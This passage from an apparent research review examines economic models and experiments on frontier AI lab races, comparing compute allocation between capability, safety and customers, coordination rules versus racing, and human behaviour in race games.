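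This result comes closest to showing when income from early sales would help. The income has to reach a small number of laboratories without attracting so many new ones that the total passes the critical number. If Habryka was right that ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, early sales brought in both money and competitors. Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, which would provide money without attracting more competitors, but no government did that for ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether the present number of frontier laboratories is above or below the critical number, because the critical number depends on the size of the prize and the danger.

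Even in the favourable case, the benefit is conditional on AGI arriving. More resources bring forward the date it arrives, T, and improve the state of safety at T. They buy time only in the sense that more useful work gets done before T.

Jensen and colleagues consider the price of compute instead. In their model, each laboratory buys as much compute as it wants at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. A laboratory's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Performance p and safety s depend on compute as follows:

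**p = B × (performance compute)^β**

**s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)**

Here, s is the odds that a laboratory avoids causing a disaster, and A and B measure how productive the laboratory is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ determines how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

For identical laboratories, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β, because doubling both kinds of compute changes a laboratory's safety by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half, safety falls by about 29 percent when θ is 2 and rises by about 19 percent when θ is one half. So the effect of cheap compute depends on how hard it is to make powerful systems safe, which was also the difference between Anthropic's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

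In the same paper, subsidizing a careful laboratory can increase the danger of a disaster, which is a problem for anyone who wants such a laboratory to use sales to reach the frontier. A large enough subsidy to one laboratory makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy often increases the danger if the laboratory is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals, because they put less effort into safety to keep up. Subsidizing a much more safety-conscious laboratory usually works better, though this depends on whether every laboratory can cause a disaster or only the winner can.

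The result about large subsidies also requires that the prize be fixed. Jensen and his co-authors note that it need not hold if laboratories value performance for its own sake. Customers create a similar problem by paying more for a better model, so a dominant seller may keep improving its models after its rivals have fallen behind. (The authors could not solve their equations exactly. They tested their claims by computer at many combinations of values, so there may be exceptions.)

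A subsidy also affects laboratories differently from income. Laboratories in this model already buy all the compute they think is worth the price, so a gift of cash would not change how much they buy, but a subsidy would because it lowers the price.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race among three laboratories during the takeoff period, the months between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, gives 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

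Capability, written F, starts at 0 and ends at 1. It grows at this rate:

**growth in F per month = φ(F) × √(x × K)**

K is the laboratory's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is its research share. The factor φ(F) measures how much AI helps AI research, and rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, four times the research compute only doubles the pace. A slower laboratory also has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages, which partly offsets the delay. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

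The model measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs:

**hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × growth in F] × e^(−S)**

h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. The other term in the brackets is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share multiplies later hazard by about 0.36.

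Slowing down therefore exposes people to each level of danger for longer, but they reach it knowing more about safety. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of that knowledge is much larger than the harm from longer exposure, because three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, and racing laboratories cross that half in about three months. Safety knowledge cuts the hazard to about a fifth of what it would be without any by the end of an 18-month race, and to less than one three-hundredth after 69 months.

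A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a valuable company and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early doesn't guarantee the prize, but a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to take one more month, and V is the amount by which total hazard would fall if all three laboratories took it. If only one does, the hazard falls by a third of V, because the other two keep their old speed. That reduction protects all three companies, but the laboratory counts only its own protection. The delay lowers the laboratory's value by about 0.25 percent because its reward arrives a month later, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning get worse. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent,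 so V must be at least 8.3 percent.

Under a common rule, all three laboratories wait together, so hazard falls by the full V and none of them falls behind a rival. The only loss is the 0.25 percent from receiving the reward later, so the laboratories accept the month's delay if V is at least 0.25 percent, compared with a threshold 33 times as high in the race.

Gan obtains these results:

| | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
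|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the table maximises the laboratories' joint profits and gives no weight to anyone else's losses in a catastrophe. Even companies that cared only about their own profits would want to go far more slowly if they could all agree. A rule that can add only a year of delay helps much less, leaving the probability of catastrophe at 47 percent.

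Requiring every racing laboratory to give safety research 25 percent of its compute lowers the probability of disaster only from 75 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and they put the remaining 75 percent of their compute into capability research. A common rule with the same safety share lowers the probability to 4.1 percent.

Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory still gains about as much from hurrying. Audits might make safety research more productive, but the laboratories would then speed up and lose roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit. These conclusions follow from how Gan set up the economic model and aren't evidence of how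 well the audits work. For example, the equations leave out the possibility that an audit leads a laboratory to delay a dangerous AI system.

If only one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the common rule would achieve. UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which rivals respond to a convincing promise of restraint by slowing down too. Gan finds that rivals can respond to a small act of restraint by either slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of the companies' value. In the baseline, they don't respond at all.

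Gan also considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. None can then get ahead, and each one's research changes the danger for all of them equally, so they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish. A laboratory that depends on selling access to its models would also give away much of what it sells if it published everything.

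### Assumptions behind Gan's numbers

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions. Gan took both, along with the number of laboratories, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how much longer the same laboratories would take if they followed a common rule, given Gan's other assumptions, but it can't show that competition leads to an 18-month takeoff period.

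The benefit of the common rule depends on the starting danger. If a race has a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The benefit depends even more on safety research making progress. If researchers learned nothing over time, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure, and laboratories wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

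For some inputs, no strength of contest will make racing laboratories choose 50 percent. This happens when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Neither case is far-fetched. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent. (The surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff in particular, so the probability for Gan's scenario should be higher.)

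Laboratories still race in these cases. When Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength and shortens the takeoff period to 12 months, the laboratories put 95 percent of their compute into capability research. When the danger is very low, impatience and the unshared part of the hazard are enough to push them past 50 percent, even without a prize. These results therefore support a difference between racing and coordination more strongly than they support any particular explanation of it.

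In Gan's model, laboratories race faster than they would under a common rule because they want the prize and because they ignore the danger they create for one another. Removing the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory instead first takes into account all the danger it creates, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

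Both calculations are right. The two causes reinforce each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. The prize's share averages 65 percent over both orders of removal, or 44 percent if the starting probability is 25 percent. The 91 percent figure depends on which cause Gan removed first, so anyone quoting it as the prize's share should state the order.

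### When racing persists

Laboratories in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it throughout. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The highest capability that people can handle safely rises at a constant rate g, while a firm at full speed advances at the faster rate of 1. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm is above the safe level, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

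The outcome depends on the hazard, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as λ, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safe level exactly as attractive as it is under the actual risk.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep to the safe level.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe level is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the danger is not.

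In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. Both firms would do better at the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone. Against a rival that always races, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down first, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

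If g rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the firms hold back. This adds an argument for early sales, because income that speeds up safety research could also make restraint easier to sustain. But early sales may also raise α, since customers tend to move to the best model, and a higher α raises both boundaries and favours racing. Fudenberg and Koh take g and α as given, so their model can't show which effect is larger.

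A safe pace also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can hide a new model until deployment, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before a rival reacts is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines monitoring when stopping is irreversible. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

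Fudenberg and Koh's result is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's result about knowledge. Armstrong's teams make one choice, so a team that learns that a rival is close can only cut its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up in response when a rival does, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from speeding up. Their model seems closer to the situation of real laboratories, which release AI systems repeatedly and react to one another. Selling a system soon after building it may therefore help by showing rivals how far the seller has got. But a laboratory could also reveal its progress without selling anything, since Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track its unreleased systems.

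### Income that buys compute

The case for early sales requires a laboratory to earn income from customers and spend it on compute, but none of these race models includes this. Armstrong's teams have no money. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors treat each firm's resources as given. Jensen's laboratories pay for compute but earn nothing until one of them wins. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits throughout, but development costs them nothing and their top speed is fixed, so the profits can't make them faster. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes both sales and the fees that companies pay for access to a language model. But it models how much companies in a market invest in safety, and they don't use the income to race towards a more powerful system.

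Gan includes customers' use of compute but not what they pay. A laboratory in the model therefore loses nothing by turning all its customers away, and in some cases it does turn them away, such as when research takes 95 percent of its compute and safety takes the other 5 percent. A real laboratory that did this would lose its revenue and probably many of its investors.

Compute in the model also doubles every six months whether or not anyone sells AI. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about that fast, but Anthropic has revenue from customers. Gan in effect adopts the first premise of Altman's overhang argument, that chips accumulate regardless.

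In Gan's capability equation, the effect of early sales depends heavily on this premise. Suppose that laboratories stop serving customers and move the freed 45 percent of their compute to capability research. If their compute still doubles every six months, the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to 14.6. If it stays at its starting level because nobody is paying for more, the period grows to about 23 months. Refusing customers doesn't change the length if compute without sales would double about every 13 months. Early sales slow the takeoff if compute would grow faster than that without them, because serving customers uses chips that could go to research, and speed it up if compute would grow more slowly.

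Safety research has a similar gap. In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends on elapsed time and on the share of compute that a laboratory gives to safety, but not on how much compute the laboratory has. Two laboratories that each give 5 percent to safety learn at the same rate, even if one has a hundred times as many chips. In terms of the product R × s, resources have no effect on safety research. This assumption excludes the main benefit that defenders claim for early sales, so the model's results can't count as evidence against that benefit.

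The common rule may depend on customers. Over 69 months, compute that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold. Laboratories under the rule would use 0.06 percent of it for capability research and 5 percent for safety, leaving almost 95 percent for customers. In the safest outcome in the table, then, laboratories sell nearly all their compute while improving their models very slowly. A laboratory would not have to fear losing customers to a faster rival, because the rule would bind rivals too. But somebody would have to pay for the 2,900-fold growth, and customers probably would not pay that much for models that hardly improve.

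If the money did run short, compute would grow more slowly and the takeoff would last even longer at the same research share. Laboratories would also have to think harder about taking compute from customers for safety research. In a separate model, Gan examines whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research.

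## Models of how a laboratory divides its computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers one laboratory under a regulator and does not model the race. The regulator wants more safety research during the takeoff period, and Gan examines whether the compute for it should come from serving customers or from capability research.

As in Gan's race model, the laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers, which leads to an 18-month takeoff period and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The regulator tries to minimize this probability within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months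 late. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

In the model, the value of services equals the quality of the AI times the square root of the compute that customers use. Each additional unit of compute that customers lose therefore reduces that value by more than the one before.

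If the compute comes from customers, capability research continues as before and every new model arrives on its original date. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but prolongs exposure to each model. Customers then keep their share of computing power but wait longer for better models.

In Gan's baseline, the extra learning time outweighs the extra exposure. Moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces the hazard 25 percent more than moving it from serving customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

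### Spending the safety compute early

Suppose the regulator leaves capability research at 50 percent and takes compute only from customers, at a constant rate. Customers can lose 11.5 percent of their services, so their share can fall to 45 × 0.885², or about 35.2 percent. That leaves 14.8 percent for safety research. Nearly tripling the safety share speeds up learning by only 36 percent, because half of the learning doesn't depend on that share and the other half has diminishing returns. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

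For the same loss of services, the laboratory lowers the probability further if it does most of the extra safety work early. The best plan Gan found with a single change of shares gives safety research 25.8 percent of compute until capability is 30 percent of the way to its endpoint, then returns it to 5 percent. This lowers the probability to 52.1 percent. A twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety research, returns to 5 percent at the halfway point and lowers the probability to 51 percent.

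"Early" here refers to capability rather than time. Progress is slow at first, so the laboratory is not 30% of the way through the takeoff until month 12 of 18, and not halfway until month 15. So it does extra safety work for most of the takeoff, stopping shortly before the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs.

Early safety work takes less value away from customers than later work does. Over the 18 months, the laboratory's compute grows eightfold and the quality of its AI models tenfold, so one percent of its compute is worth about 8.5 times as much to customers at the end as at the start. In the model, however, one percent of compute produces the same amount of safety knowledge at any time. Safety knowledge reduces only the danger still to come, so knowledge gained early reduces more danger than knowledge gained in the last month.

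Part of this result comes from a questionable assumption, which the race model shares, that learning depends on the share of compute and not on the number of chips. If the part of safety research that needs compute grew with the square root of the number of chips, compute growth would no longer favour early work, but the improving quality of the models and the shrinking amount of danger ahead still would.

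Christiano and many defenders of early sales expect safety research to become much more productive as models approach the dangerous level. Gan finds that this can reverse the advice to start early only if productivity rises more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period, and even that may not be enough. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), tests the same idea with a 12-month pause in capability research during which the freed compute goes to safety. Starting the pause at once lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The best starting date hardly moves if productivity triples, or if half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last ones. If both are true, the best starting date is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

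The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when going too fast is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's model, slowing down late would be much better only if productivity rose by more than a factor of three or early findings went out of date faster. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

### Who should pay

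Whether capability research or customers should give up compute depends on how much of the research compute customers can use after the takeoff period. The laboratory no longer needs capability research then, which frees half its compute. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so slowing research hurts them a lot by delaying that increase. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the laboratory built the chips' data centres for training, their share stays at 45 percent and a delay hurts them much less.

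Gan compares the two sources at the point where customers have already given up enough to raise safety to 14.8 percent:

| Source of the next unit of safety compute | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

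(The units are the model's own and are useful only for comparison.)

If customers can use 63.5 percent of the laboratory's compute after the takeoff period, the laboratory gives up the same amount whether it takes safety compute from customers or from capability research. Gan calls this percentage the funding threshold. Above it, the laboratory gives up less by taking the compute from customers, and below it, by taking the compute from capability research.

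In the baseline, customers' share after the takeoff period lies between 45 and 95 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, capability research is therefore always the cheaper source, and if it is below 45 percent, customers are. Several assumptions can push it past one of these limits:

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
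| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 75.2% |
| Research speed is proportional to research compute, not to its square root | 41.1% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| The value of services grows with the fourth root of their quantity, not the square root | 239.9% |
| The value of services grows with their quantity to the power 0.75 | 42.9% |
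| The takeoff period lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% |

The threshold rises when customers may lose more services, because each further cut hurts them more. It also rises when most safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Extra safety compute then achieves little, while slower capability research still leaves more time for all the learning. The threshold falls when research speed responds strongly to compute, because each cut to research compute then causes a longer delay. The 75 percent starting probability doesn't affect the threshold, because changing it scales the hazard from both sources equally.

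The assumption about the value of services matters most, and the evidence Gan cites points away from the baseline. Estimates of demand for language models suggest that a 1 percent rise in price reduces use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, the value of each additional unit falls much faster than under the baseline's square root. The threshold would then be far above 100 percent, and the compute should come from capability research. Customers may respond more strongly to price over longer periods, so these estimates aren't conclusive. But they make the baseline's conclusion that the compute should come from customers, if customers can use all the freed compute, less certain than its exact threshold suggests.

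Under the baseline limit on lost services, the timing of safety work matters more than whether the laboratory takes compute for it from customers alone or from research too. Even if customers can use none of the freed compute, cutting research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 57.7 to 54.8 percent under a constant split, and from 51 to 50.1 percent under the twelve-stage plan. Where the compute comes from matters more if the regulator accepts much larger losses. If it lets customers lose 69.1 percent of services, the probability is 30 percent under the best twelve-stage plan that takes compute only from them. A plan that also cuts research lowers it to 21.1 percent, even if customers can use all the freed compute.

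### When research already takes most of the compute

In the baseline, capability research starts with 50 percent of the compute. If it starts with more than 64 percent, taking compute for safety from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers can use everything research frees later.

Taking one percentage point of compute from research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months when research has 50 percent of compute and by 0.09 months when it has 65 percent, because one point is a smaller part of a larger research programme. A laboratory that gives research the larger share also has less compute serving customers, so losing a point affects those customers more.

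Gan applies this result to Anthropic's accounts, which imply that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent between January and June 2026. Other uses therefore accounted for at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Because 73 percent is more than 64 percent, Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research.

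But the 73 percent also includes safety research, free users and the company's internal use. If paying customers accounted for 27 percent, those other uses would have to take only nine percent of compute to bring capability research down to 64 percent. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below the line. The figures are shares of spending, not of chips. The 2025 figure also falls on the other side of the line, so the recommendation would have changed within about a year.

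Gan has a better argument that doesn't depend on the 64 percent. Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, and describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". It therefore seems to keep chips for research that it could use to serve customers, which suggests it values those chips more than the revenue they could earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which is worth less to a regulator concerned about catastrophe. Such a regulator would cut research before cutting customers' compute any further.

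### Safety work that also advances capability

These results assume that safety research doesn't make models more powerful. Gan also tests a case in which compute spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount spent on capability research. If the regulator holds safety at a constant 14.5 percent of compute, all of it taken from compute that would otherwise serve customers, the probability of catastrophe rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

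The effect is small because capability research already has half the compute. The extra safety work makes capability research only about 2 percent faster, and the takeoff period ends less than a week sooner. The regulator loses more by not knowing about this side effect. Customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they have lost, so a regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety and lower the probability to about 53 percent. Not knowing how productive safety research is matters much less. In ten versions of the model with the baseline limit on lost services and no effect of safety work on capability, the regulator's fixed plan is never more than 0.15 percentage points worse than the best constant split tested.

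The side effect is much larger if a rule allows very little capability research. One proposal from the AI Futures Project reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, again a ratio of one fifth. That would double the effective compute for capability research, making it about 41 percent faster if research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model.

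The common rule in Gan's race model, which gives 0.06 percent of compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety, is even more vulnerable. If safety work advances capability one fifth as much per unit of compute as capability research does, it would contribute about 17 times as much to capability as the research the rule permits. In Gan's capability equation, that shortens the takeoff period from 69 months to about 45. A rule that limits capability research this strictly therefore also has to control what safety researchers do.

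The AI Futures Project expects a minimum share of computing power for safety research to be difficult to enforce, because most research would mix safety and capability, and a company knows much more about its own work than a regulator does. The group suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models they sell. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, adjust the publication rules, and raise the minimum later.

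### Assumptions about danger and compliance

The size of these reductions in risk depends on figures that the AI Futures Project offered only "for the sake of example". The group supposed a probability of 75 percent, which regulation based on outside risk assessments could lower to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates from it that a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

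If the same pause would lower the probability only to 50 percent, the twelve-stage plan leaves it at 58.1 percent instead of 51. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes but the models are just as dangerous, the probability is 97.9 percent at full speed, and moving 9.5 percent of compute from customers to safety lowers it only to 96.8 percent. The reductions are also smaller when the starting probability is lower. From 25 percent, the constant plan reaches 16.3 percent and the twelve-stage plan 13.8 percent.

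The laboratory also obeys the regulator and has no aims of its own. It therefore cannot respond to safer technology by speeding up, whereas the laboratories in Gan's race model do so and cancel part of the benefit. The model represents rivals only through the 12-month limit on delay, which does not affect the plans described here because none of them delays capability by more than about three months.

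### If compute depends on sales

This model, like the race model, assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the laboratory earns, which is its most serious limitation for the question of early sales. Under one policy in the companion paper by Gan, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats the original path of capability research with a much smaller share of its larger stock of compute. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, yet compute grows 32-fold, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 2 percent. A real laboratory would need some other source of money for those 30 months.

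Gan defends the assumption by pointing out that laboratories order compute years in advance, so a fall in sales would affect the supply only later. This is partly convincing, but laboratories still need money to pay for those orders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has roughly $800 billion of compute commitments and about $131 billion in cash. That cash would cover only about a sixth of the commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that they could put heavy pressure on the company's margins if demand slowed.

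An invented example shows how the answer could change. A laboratory has 100 units of compute, and its income from customers would pay for another 300 by next year. That income is proportional to the compute serving customers and pays for all the new chips. The laboratory raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 15 percent, taking the difference from either customers or capability research, and keeps the new split next year.

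| Next year | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Split (research / safety / customers) | 50 / 15 / 35 | 40 / 15 / 45 |
| Research compute if total compute grows regardless | 200 | 160 |
| Total compute if it depends on sales | 333 | 400 |
| Research compute in that case | 167 | 160 |
| Safety compute in that case | 50 | 60 |
| Customers' compute in that case | 117 | 180 |

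If compute grows regardless of sales, taking some from customers leaves capability research with 200 units, the same as with no change. If compute depends on sales, research falls to 167 units, almost as low as if the laboratory had taken the compute from research directly. Customers also end up with 117 units instead of 180, because they lose the compute taken from them and then lose more as lower sales slow its growth. Since taking compute from customers also no longer keeps new models on schedule, capability research looks like the better source.

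The result also depends on how income responds. If demand responds to price as weakly as the short-run estimates suggest, a laboratory with less to sell could raise its prices and lose little income. Capability research would then stay close to 200 units even if the compute came out of the customers' share. Cutting research could also reduce income, because customers might leave for a rival with better models. If income fell by the same 22 percent as in the first column, the laboratory would have 133 units for research and 150 for customers.

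In this example, safety research gets at least 50 units with either source, compared with 20 if its share had stayed at 5 percent. The larger share would give safety research less compute than the old one only if the lost income cut next year's total compute by more than two thirds, from 400 units to below 133.

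## Experiments and field studies of people in races

Economic models assume that competitors do whatever benefits them most. People often don't, so researchers have also studied how they behave in races, both in games played for small sums of money and in science.

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the experiment closest to an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

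Each participant played a company in a technological race against a randomly chosen rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's earlier choices and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

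The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 units each. In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Unsafe development also risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

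### Why the trailing player is tempted

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and two players are about to start the fifth round. Both have chosen Safe every time, except that one of them chose Unsafe once. That player leads by 4.5 steps to 4 and has earned 5.4 units to the other's 3.6. If the race ends after this round, the experiment's rules give these expected earnings:

| Trailing player's choice | Leader's choice | Trailing player's earnings | Leader's earnings |
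|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 4.2 | 81.9 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 5.6 | 81.6 |

The trailing player does better with Unsafe whatever the leader does. If the leader chooses Safe, an Unsafe move turns certain defeat into a tie but carries a 12 percent risk of a setback (one Unsafe choice in five rounds, times 60 percent). If the leader chooses Unsafe, the trailing player loses anyway but earns 2 units instead of 0.6, and losers face no risk of a setback. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the tie is worth about 46 units.

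The leader prefers that both players choose Safe. But a leader who expects the trailing player to choose Unsafe does better by choosing Unsafe too, because choosing Safe would mean losing half the prize.

But the race will probably continue, and then every Unsafe choice adds to the risk at the end. Over a whole race, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. Always choosing Unsafe would therefore leave a pair much worse off in the two riskier groups but slightly better off in the 10 percent group, so Unsafe choices in that group were hardly a mistake.

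### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, would affect how often the player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

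The experimenters then looked for other patterns. The table below converts estimates from their fullest statistical model into probabilities for a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe.

| Difference between players | Chance of choosing Unsafe | Statistically significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 65% | Yes |
| One full step behind, after both chose Safe | 57% | Barely |
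| Chose Unsafe in the first round | 55% | No |
| Maximum risk of 90 percent, not 10 percent | 45% | No |
| Picked the riskiest gamble, not the safest | 47% | No |

The rival's last move has the largest estimated effect, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that competitors react to each other. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. In another analysis that allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe choices than others, the 65 percent estimate falls to 57 percent and just misses statistical significance.

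The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate is significant only when the model accounts for the player's first choice, and it applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those a step behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose it again. One difficulty is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead, which can hide any effect of being behind.

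The results also don't establish that being behind matters more than the level of risk. The two estimates are imprecise enough to overlap, and the simple averages show fewer Unsafe choices at the two higher risks. That difference is also hard to interpret, because the experimenters ran the groups at different times and did not assign people to them at random. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

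The results from the two riskier groups are the most striking. With a 90 percent maximum risk, a pair that always raced would have lost almost everything, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one, as the experimenters acknowledge.

### A race with a comparison group

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared people with and without a rival. Students at Arizona State University guessed whether most of the 25 black tiles in a grid were yellow or blue underneath. They could uncover one tile a second. Uncovering more tiles made a correct guess more likely but left less time for other grids. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents.

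Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier student and earned nothing for any grid that the earlier student had already guessed correctly. The students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles before guessing and were less accurate.

Competition might also make people work harder, which could make up for the haste. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex had another set of students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They found no evidence that competition made students solve the problems faster, but the result was inconclusive.

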